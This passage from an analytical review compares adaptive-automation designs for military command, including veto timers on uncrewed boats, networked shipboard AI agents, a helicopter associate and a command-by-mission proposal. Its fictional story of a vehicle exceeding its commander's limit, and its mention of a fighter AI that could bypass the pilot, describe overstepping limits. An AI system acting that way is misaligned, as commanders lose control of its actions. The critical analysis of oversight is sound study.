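| Dutch framework, 2009 | One task on one track | Slow answers, open signals, track counts | The user, in working agreements | The machine announces an action and the officer can intervene | Eight naval officers on a simulated ship |
| TNO pattern for uncrewed boats, 2026 | One step of a decision, or one type of action | Not specified | Users, before the mission | A visible timer runs, and the action starts when it expires | Four naval experts judged the interfaces |
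| Intelligent Ship, Britain | The work of an AI agent, such as planning a route | Left open; workload, threat and trust are candidates | Left to future policy | In some modes, the operator accepts or vetoes a proposal | Five runs with military operators in a simulator |
| Munich cockpit associate | One task in a helicopter mission | A neglected task, a forecast overload or a critical event | The designers, in fixed rules | The associate announces what it has taken over | Military helicopter crews in a simulator |
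| STAR-SKY, simulated fighter | Control of height and heading | A recommendation from the AI | Doctrine and rules of engagement | The pilot accepts or rejects the offer | A small pilot study |
| Referral by task load, 2025 | The classification of one contact | The machine's uncertainty and the human's load | The designer, through the costs of mistakes | None; the human decides whatever the machine refers | 14 volunteers at a simulated radar screen |
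| DASH 3 planning aids, 2025 | Nothing; the aids only advise | None | Not applicable | People choose the plan | American, Canadian and British operators |
| Command model for a ground vehicle, 2026 | The execution of a mission | Conditions in the commander's order | The commander | The vehicle asks first, if its radio link works | Nothing; the example is fictional |

### Eight named levels for uncrewed boats

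TNO's latest design is for a fleet of uncrewed surface vessels under human supervision. In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) started from an eight-level scale that NASA researchers had published in 2003 and gave each level a name. The team included Neerincx, whose model of task load was part of the earlier Dutch trigger.

| Level | Name | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
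| 1 | Human | Does everything without automation |
| 2 | Operated | Does every step, with automation as a tool |
| 3 | Informed | Creates and assigns tasks, and closely supervises the machine as it carries them out |
| 4 | Task delegation | Chooses among tasks the machine proposes; if no choice comes in time, the machine starts the one it prefers |
| 5 | Play delegation | Sets goals and constraints, and has a limited time to veto the prepared plan the machine selects |
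| 6 | Goal delegation | Sets goals, and can intervene only after the machine has started a task |
| 7 | Mission delegation with veto | Sets a mission, hears from the machine only when necessary, and can override it only after it has started |
| 8 | Mission delegation | Sets a mission and has no further contact with the machine |

Van Tuijn and colleagues describe the human as "in the loop" at levels 2 to 4, meaning actively involved in each decision. At levels 5 to 7 the human is "on the loop", supervising with a chance to intervene. But levels 4 and 5 differ little, because at both the machine acts if the human does not respond in time. The name of level 7 is misleading, since its veto comes after the action has begun and so gives less protection than the veto at level 5.

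The team's main proposal is to use different levels for different steps of one decision. It divides a decision into observing, orienting (interpreting the observations), deciding and acting, a cycle that military planners often use.

- **Observe, level 6.** The software gathers and ranks the detections, and the operator can open the detailed data.
- **Orient, mostly level 6.** The software labels the contact and explains why. The operator can check the label against an unfiltered view.
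- **Decide, mostly level 4.** The software ranks possible actions and gives its reasons. The operator can choose one or create another.
- **Act, level 4 or 6.** A critical action needs the operator's approval, while the boat carries out routine manoeuvres, such as keeping clear of another vessel, by itself.

The steps correspond closely to the four functions that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens separated in 2000. The pattern adds a useful division within the last step, where the level of automation depends on how sensitive the action is. Unlike the 2009 framework, it doesn't vary the level from one contact to another. A navy could combine the two, so that the software interprets airliners by itself but leaves the operator to interpret suspect boats.

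Van Tuijn and colleagues explain how to divide a decision more fully than they explain when to change the division. Users configure the pattern's two ways of acting before the mission, and the design allows controlled switching between them. However, the pattern has no equivalent of the Dutch trigger, because no event or measurement is specified that would cause a switch.

They warn that operators using their pattern may misunderstand who is in control, and that high autonomy in the early steps may lead operators to rely too much on the machine and intervene too late. The loss of the British Tornado illustrates the second risk. The Patriot crew had authority over the last step, but this gave no protection against the machine's mistake in an earlier one.

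### Is silence approval?

Van Tuijn and colleagues describe the safeguard for critical actions in two ways. In the general pattern, the system acts "only after human approval". In the detailed version, it acts after explicit approval "or the expiry of a visible time-to-veto interval", so an operator who does nothing during that interval has in effect approved the action.

The same ambiguity affects the design's strongest protection. Designers can lock a critical task to "human-approved execution" so that nobody can switch it to autonomous execution during the mission. But that mode uses the timer, so unless designers also disable the timer, the lock guarantees only that the operator will have a chance to object.

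Silence can mean that the operator agrees, is still thinking, has not seen the message or has left the screen. Suppose four boats propose critical actions at the same moment, each with a 30-second timer, and the operator needs 12 seconds to judge one proposal. When the timers expire, the operator has judged two proposals, is halfway through the third and has not looked at the fourth. The third and fourth actions start, and a log that recorded only the mode would list them as human-approved.

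Under command by veto, silence also counts as approval, but only while the commander is present or listening, whereas a timer runs out whether or not anyone is paying attention. Displaying the timer helps an operator who is looking at the right part of the screen, but not one who is busy with another boat.

A safer design would set, for each action, what happens if the operator does not respond before the timer expires. Without a response, a boat should still turn to avoid a collision, but it should not fire a warning shot. The system could also start the timer only after the operator has opened the proposal, or provide one key that pauses all timers. Each of these changes would slow the response, which may be unacceptable in a missile attack. A navy that wants the machine to act without consent in such cases should state that in the rule instead of calling it human approval.

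The evaluation could not show how operators would handle the timers. Two naval experts tried interfaces for levels 4 and 6 in a scenario that progressed from low urgency to an acute threat. They saw strengths in both and had no clear preference overall. The team then designed the mixed pattern and had two more experts judge it in a similar way. Van Tuijn and colleagues conclude that mixed levels fit real conditions best, though they acknowledge that they have not fully evaluated the pattern's claimed benefits. Different experts judged the uniform and mixed designs, and the published results report their preferences but no measurements of workload, speed or mistakes.

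### Several AI agents on one ship

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) studied how several machines should work together with several officers, a problem that did not arise in the Dutch framework. *Intelligent Ship Phase 2* (Cooke and Tate, 2023) describes a simulated warship with about ten AI agents from different suppliers. One agent planned safe navigation, another managed power and propulsion, and another set priorities for repairing damage. SYCOIEA, a tool from an earlier programme, assessed threats and recommended responses, which the operator could accept or veto depending on the mode.

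Dstl's military advisers played the commanding officer, air-warfare officer, principal warfare officer, officer of the watch and marine engineering officer. In the scenario, an enemy was blockading a vital shipping route, and the designers used the English Channel as that route. The ship sailed ahead of a carrier group to gather information. The later tests divided this mission into episodes of about 30 minutes, including air defence and damage control.

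The final evaluation compared two ways of using the agents. In the stand-alone arrangement, each agent advised its own operator, and people passed information between the agents. In the networked arrangement, the agents exchanged information directly and worked out proposals together. Tate, Purvis and colleagues call this a "team of AIs" in *The UK's Intelligent Ship project*. They asked the operators to rate their workload, situation awareness and trust after each episode.

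With networked agents, operators felt less hurried and possibly less mentally burdened, particularly in air defence and damage control. But their situation awareness appeared to fall while they planned the mission and sailed into the area. Their trust scores also fell.

Dstl calls these results only indicative, since there were five runs, few operators and little time for training. The networked runs also came first, so the operators had more practice by the stand-alone runs, which could explain their better situation awareness and higher trust in those runs. But practice does not explain the workload result well, because it should have made the later, stand-alone runs feel easier. The relief from time pressure is therefore the more credible finding, although tiredness in the later runs could have contributed to it.

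The fall in trust is also hard to interpret. Tate and colleagues describe it as a fall in trust in the system, while Cooke and Tate report it for "propensity to trust", a part of the questionnaire that measures general attitudes to automation with statements such as "Automated systems generally work well". Someone could become more cautious about automation in general and still trust the agent that had just helped in an air attack.

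In the first two evaluations, operators kept checking by voice that the system was doing what it should, because many automatic processes gave little confirmation. The software company CGI built a display to show which agent was doing what, but the laboratory's servers could not run it together with the agents in the final evaluation. If an agent shows nothing while it calculates, an officer may think it has failed and start doing the task by hand.

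The project also tested how well an enemy could predict the ship's behaviour. An agent that used only what an opponent could observe predicted the ship's changes of course with 50% to 90% accuracy, depending on how precise the prediction had to be. Part of this predictability comes from the rules for avoiding collisions, which a ship might ignore in battle. Still, the result complicates the case for predictable automation, because behaviour that a crew can anticipate may also be easier for an opponent to anticipate.

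In the third and last phase, the team designed an air-defence crew around the work rather than the navy's existing posts. In *Human Autonomy Teaming in Naval C2* (2024), Tate and Cooke describe two additions needed when there are many agents. A team manager would distribute tasks between people and agents. Arbitrators would resolve conflicts, for example when one agent would turn the ship to give a weapon a clear line of fire and another would hold course to avoid a merchant ship.

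Arbitration could hide disagreements, which the Dutch design deliberately signals to the officer. If two agents disagree about a contact and an arbitrator settles the matter, the officer may receive one confident recommendation and never learn of the dispute. Tate and Cooke want arbitration to be explainable, but an explanation helps only if the officer has a reason to ask for it. A display could show unresolved doubt next to the recommendation.

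The team envisaged levels of automation that change with workload, threat and the operator's trust. An officer might also take manual control in peacetime to stay in practice and learn the agents' limitations. When the British project ended, fifteen years after the Dutch framework, Tate and Cooke had not settled how and when the levels should change, and they called for a clear policy on it.

### A cockpit associate that holds back

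Researchers in Munich did work out when to intervene, for military helicopter crews who also direct reconnaissance drones. Their associate is software that behaves like a reserved extra crew member. It leaves the crew to do their job for as long as possible, and then follows three rules:

1. If the crew's attention is not on the most important task, guide it there.
2. If the crew are overloaded even so, change the situation into one they can handle.
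3. If they cannot do the task at all and failure would cost too much, take it over as a last resort.

To apply the rules, the associate keeps a detailed plan of the mission and works out what the crew are doing from their gaze, speech and use of the controls. Each task in its model has eight values for the demands it makes on sight, hearing, thought and response. The associate estimates the crew's workload now and later in the plan by adding up these demands and allowing for conflicts between them. It reacts to neglected tasks, predicted peaks in workload and critical events, such as a threat to a drone.

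The associate then checks whether the crew are already working on the problem and, if not, whether they have the capacity to deal with it. If they have, it displays a message to draw their attention to the problem. Otherwise, it makes the task easier, perhaps by offering a single button that carries out the solution, or raises the level of automation. It takes over the task itself only when the risk is high.

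In one simulated mission, a heavily loaded helicopter took off from a landing zone as enemy troops approached. The pilot was busy with a difficult take-off and a sharp turn in the route, and had not completed the after-take-off checklist, which switches on the helicopter's electronic defences. The associate detected both the pilot's overload and the danger, and completed the checklist itself. The pilot rated this as supportive and well timed.

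The rules match the size of the intervention to the problem more closely than the Dutch switch, which moves a whole group of tracks to a higher level of automation. They also give the crew less control over the limits than working agreements do, because the software's built-in risk assessment determines when the software may take over.

The researchers had crews assess 45 of the associate's interventions in detail. The crews felt supported in 84% of them and found 87% useful, but the type of intervention was clear to them in only 78%. In roughly ten of the 45, a crew member was unsure what kind of help the associate was giving. That is a substantial share for a system designed to behave like a good colleague, and the researchers want it to announce changes in the division of work earlier.

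The associate corrected some serious mistakes, for example by lowering the landing gear at the last moment. But the crews never flew comparable missions without the associate, so the study cannot show how many of these mistakes they would have noticed themselves. All 45 assessments also came from a few crews, so they are much weaker evidence than 45 separate opinions.

### Offers to take the controls

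STAR-SKY, a testbed for future air combat, lets the pilot make the final decision on each switch of control. In *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues (2026) had participants fly a simulated Rafale fighter. They had to strike ground targets, refuel in the air, avoid missiles and forbidden airspace, and use information from a drone. Participants flew without assistance in the reference condition, could turn on a simple autopilot in the manual condition, and could accept or reject an AI's offer to take over height and heading in the dynamic condition.

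| Average result | No assistance | Autopilot | AI offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 64% | 81% | 89% |
| Missed strikes | 33.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Workload rating (0 to 20) | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |
| Alertness rating (0 to 5) | 2.75 | 3.0 | 4.4 |

Paul and colleagues see these results as evidence that dynamic allocation improves performance and reduces mental load. They do not report the number of participants or a significance test, but the averages suggest a very small group. The three percentages for missed strikes correspond to eight, three and two misses in 24. With three targets per flight, that would be eight flights in each condition, or four people flying each condition twice. The AI's advantage over the ordinary autopilot would then be one strike.

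The order of the flights may also have improved the AI's results, because the mission was essentially the same each time and people usually improve with repetition. Paul and colleagues list the six sessions as reference, manual, dynamic, then the same three again. If everyone flew them in that order, the dynamic flights came later on average than the reference flights (position 4.5 versus 2.5).

In this form, STAR-SKY is adaptable rather than adaptive. Paul and colleagues also foresee a version that could bypass the pilot and take control in time-critical situations. The pilot study did not include this version, so it did not test whether pilots would accept it.

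### Which contacts to refer to a human

An older way of relieving an officer is for the machine to sort all the contacts and pass on only some of them. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, calculated which ones it should pass on if people make more mistakes when they have more to do. The machine first estimates the probability *p* that each contact is hostile. If it refers *w* contacts in total, the value of referring this one is

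*R*(*p*, *w*) = *A*(*p*) − *H*(*p*, *w*),

where *A* is the expected cost if the machine classifies the contact and *H* is the expected cost if the human does. When correct answers cost nothing, these are

*A*(*p*) = the smaller of (1 − *p*)*F* and *pM*

*H*(*p*, *w*) = *c* + (1 − *p*)*f*(*w*)*F* + *pm*(*w*)*M*.

*F* is the penalty for calling a harmless contact hostile, *M* is the penalty for missing a hostile one, and *c* is the penalty for each referral. The human's false-alarm rate, *f*, and miss rate, *m*, depend on the load. For each possible load, the machine ranks the contacts by *R* and adds up the highest *w* values. It then chooses the load with the largest total. Kaza and colleagues proved that this minimises the expected penalty.

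The experiments used *F* = 8, *M* = 12 and no penalty for referral. People who correctly followed the decision rules would raise false alarms on 4.6% of harmless contacts and miss 13% of hostile ones, but they had time for only about ten contacts in a two-minute round. In a simple model by Kaza and colleagues, the system classifies the rest at random, which raises the false-alarm rate to about 20% and the miss rate to about 25% when there are 15 contacts. These rates give the following values.

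| Machine's estimate that the contact is hostile | Value of referral with up to 10 contacts | Value of referral with 15 contacts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.15 | −1.37 |
| 40% | 3.96 | 2.64 |
| 70% | 1.20 | −0.20 |
| 95% | −1.10 | −2.57 |

The machine should refer the contact to the human at 40%, where the best action is least certain, under either workload. At 70%, it should do so only if the human has time. At 95%, the machine should keep the contact, because a human reassessing it is more likely to make a serious mistake.

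This is nearly the opposite of the thirty-track example, in which the officer kept the suspect and hostile tracks. The formula treats the human as a second classifier with known error rates and does not account for who should be responsible for the answer. That may be acceptable when someone can correct the label, but if the label leads to a launch, a navy would have to add a rule that sends every hostile contact to a person, whatever the value of *R*. The formula also assumes that the human's and the machine's errors are independent for a given type of contact, but on a ship both may depend on the same faulty radar reading.

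Kaza and colleagues tested the method with volunteers at a simulated radar screen. They first measured error rates at loads of 6, 9, 12 and 15 contacts. Another group then worked through 12 batches of 30 contacts under two policies, one that used the formula and one that referred seven contacts at random. Across the 14 people analysed, the formula led to a much lower penalty for mistakes (*p* < .001).

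Random referral is a weak baseline, though. In the researchers' computer simulations, a third policy that always referred the same number of contacts but chose them with the formula did almost as well as the full method. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from choosing the right contacts rather than from adjusting their number. This is useful for a command centre, because a steady load is easier to plan for and needs no switching.

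Error rates under heavy loads may be higher than reported, because the analysis excluded ten of the 28 people in the first experiment for completing less than 55% of their tasks. An adaptive system is supposed to help people like these, who could not keep up.

### Planning aids in the US Air Force

The best-known current trials of AI in command and control are the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments. The published results of the 2025 trials concern AI tools that advise operators. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the tools in DASH 3, held in Las Vegas in September 2025, proposed courses of action and people made the final decisions. Operators could ignore a proposal or build on it, and authority did not shift between them and the tools, so the experiment tested decision support rather than adaptive automation.

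The tools did well as decision support. Six companies and an Air Force team worked with American, Canadian and British operators on problems such as planning an airstrike or moving aircraft from a damaged base. The tools generated courses of action in less than a minute, and experts judged 97% of the best tool's proposals viable. People working without the tools took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their proposals were viable.

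Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) adds qualifications from Colonel John Ohlund, who led the effort. The organisers deliberately gave the operators unfamiliar problems, and one participant had only two years' training. The company behind the best tool had prepared the briefing data in advance so that its software could use them. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan, and none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. The comparison also favours the machine because it is between the best of several tools and typical human performance.

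Advice in such quantities can still shift authority to software in practice. Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy* reports that in the previous experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes for a single problem, so officers will only see a shortlist. The software that makes the shortlist therefore rejects most of the options, even though a person formally makes the decision.

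The trials continued in 2026. Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*, reported faster decisions and better teamwork between people and machines in a battle-management experiment, and Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, reported on a further round in September. Tools that only advise could produce both of Host's results, so those results are not evidence that authority now shifts between people and machines during the work. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, writes that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions before they are comfortable with AI agents. Working agreements were meant to supply those permissions.

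### Command instead of continuous control

Some researchers think it is a mistake to try to keep a person supervising the machine. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that a military should command autonomous machines as it commands people. The commander would state the mission's purpose, its limits and the acceptable risk, and the machine would decide how to carry out the mission. Western forces call this approach mission command when the subordinate is human.

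They contrast it with "meaningful human control", a common demand in debates about autonomous weapons, which they take to mean that an operator can oversee a system directly and intervene. They argue that this is impractical in war because an enemy can jam the radio link that supervision depends on, and waiting for a human gives up the speed that made autonomy attractive. They add that militaries already assign responsibility through command, so a commander who delegates a mission remains accountable for it.

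The point about jamming is strong for an uncrewed vehicle far from its operator, but weaker in a ship's command centre, where the officer and the machine are in the same room. The contrast is also too sharp, since Hepworth and colleagues accept that control does not have to mean steering the machine by hand. A working agreement already combines limits set in advance with the ability to intervene later.

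Their main illustration is a fictional story about an uncrewed ground vehicle that has to take an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks a partly concealed one. Under its orders, the vehicle must report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the travel time. Dust on the track slows the vehicle, adding 2% to 3%, which is within the limit. Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the only suitable detour adds 7%.

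The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but the message does not get through. The vehicle then decides that the commander's purpose, to save the soldier and stay concealed, justifies the detour, and sets off. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

The vehicle exceeded one of the order's limits to serve its purpose, which a working agreement would never allow. Most readers will still agree with the detour, since stopping to wait could have killed the soldier. Approval also came only after the detour had begun. This matters little when the result is a longer drive, but approval after a missile launch would come too late.

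Hepworth and colleagues use the story to revise an earlier assessment of which principles of mission command can apply to machines. They change the answer for four principles, including shared understanding and disciplined initiative, from "yes and no" to "yes", in some cases with qualifications. The story cannot support that change, because its authors decided that the vehicle would interpret the order sensibly. Whether real machines would do so still needs testing.

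The story also shows a weakness that an enemy could exploit. If the machine gets more freedom when its link breaks, an enemy can choose when that happens by jamming the link. A commander could reduce the danger by stating in the order what the machine may do when it loses contact. For example, the order might allow a detour of up to 10% but no use of weapons. These rules would again be working agreements, with separate limits for when the machine cannot reach an operator.
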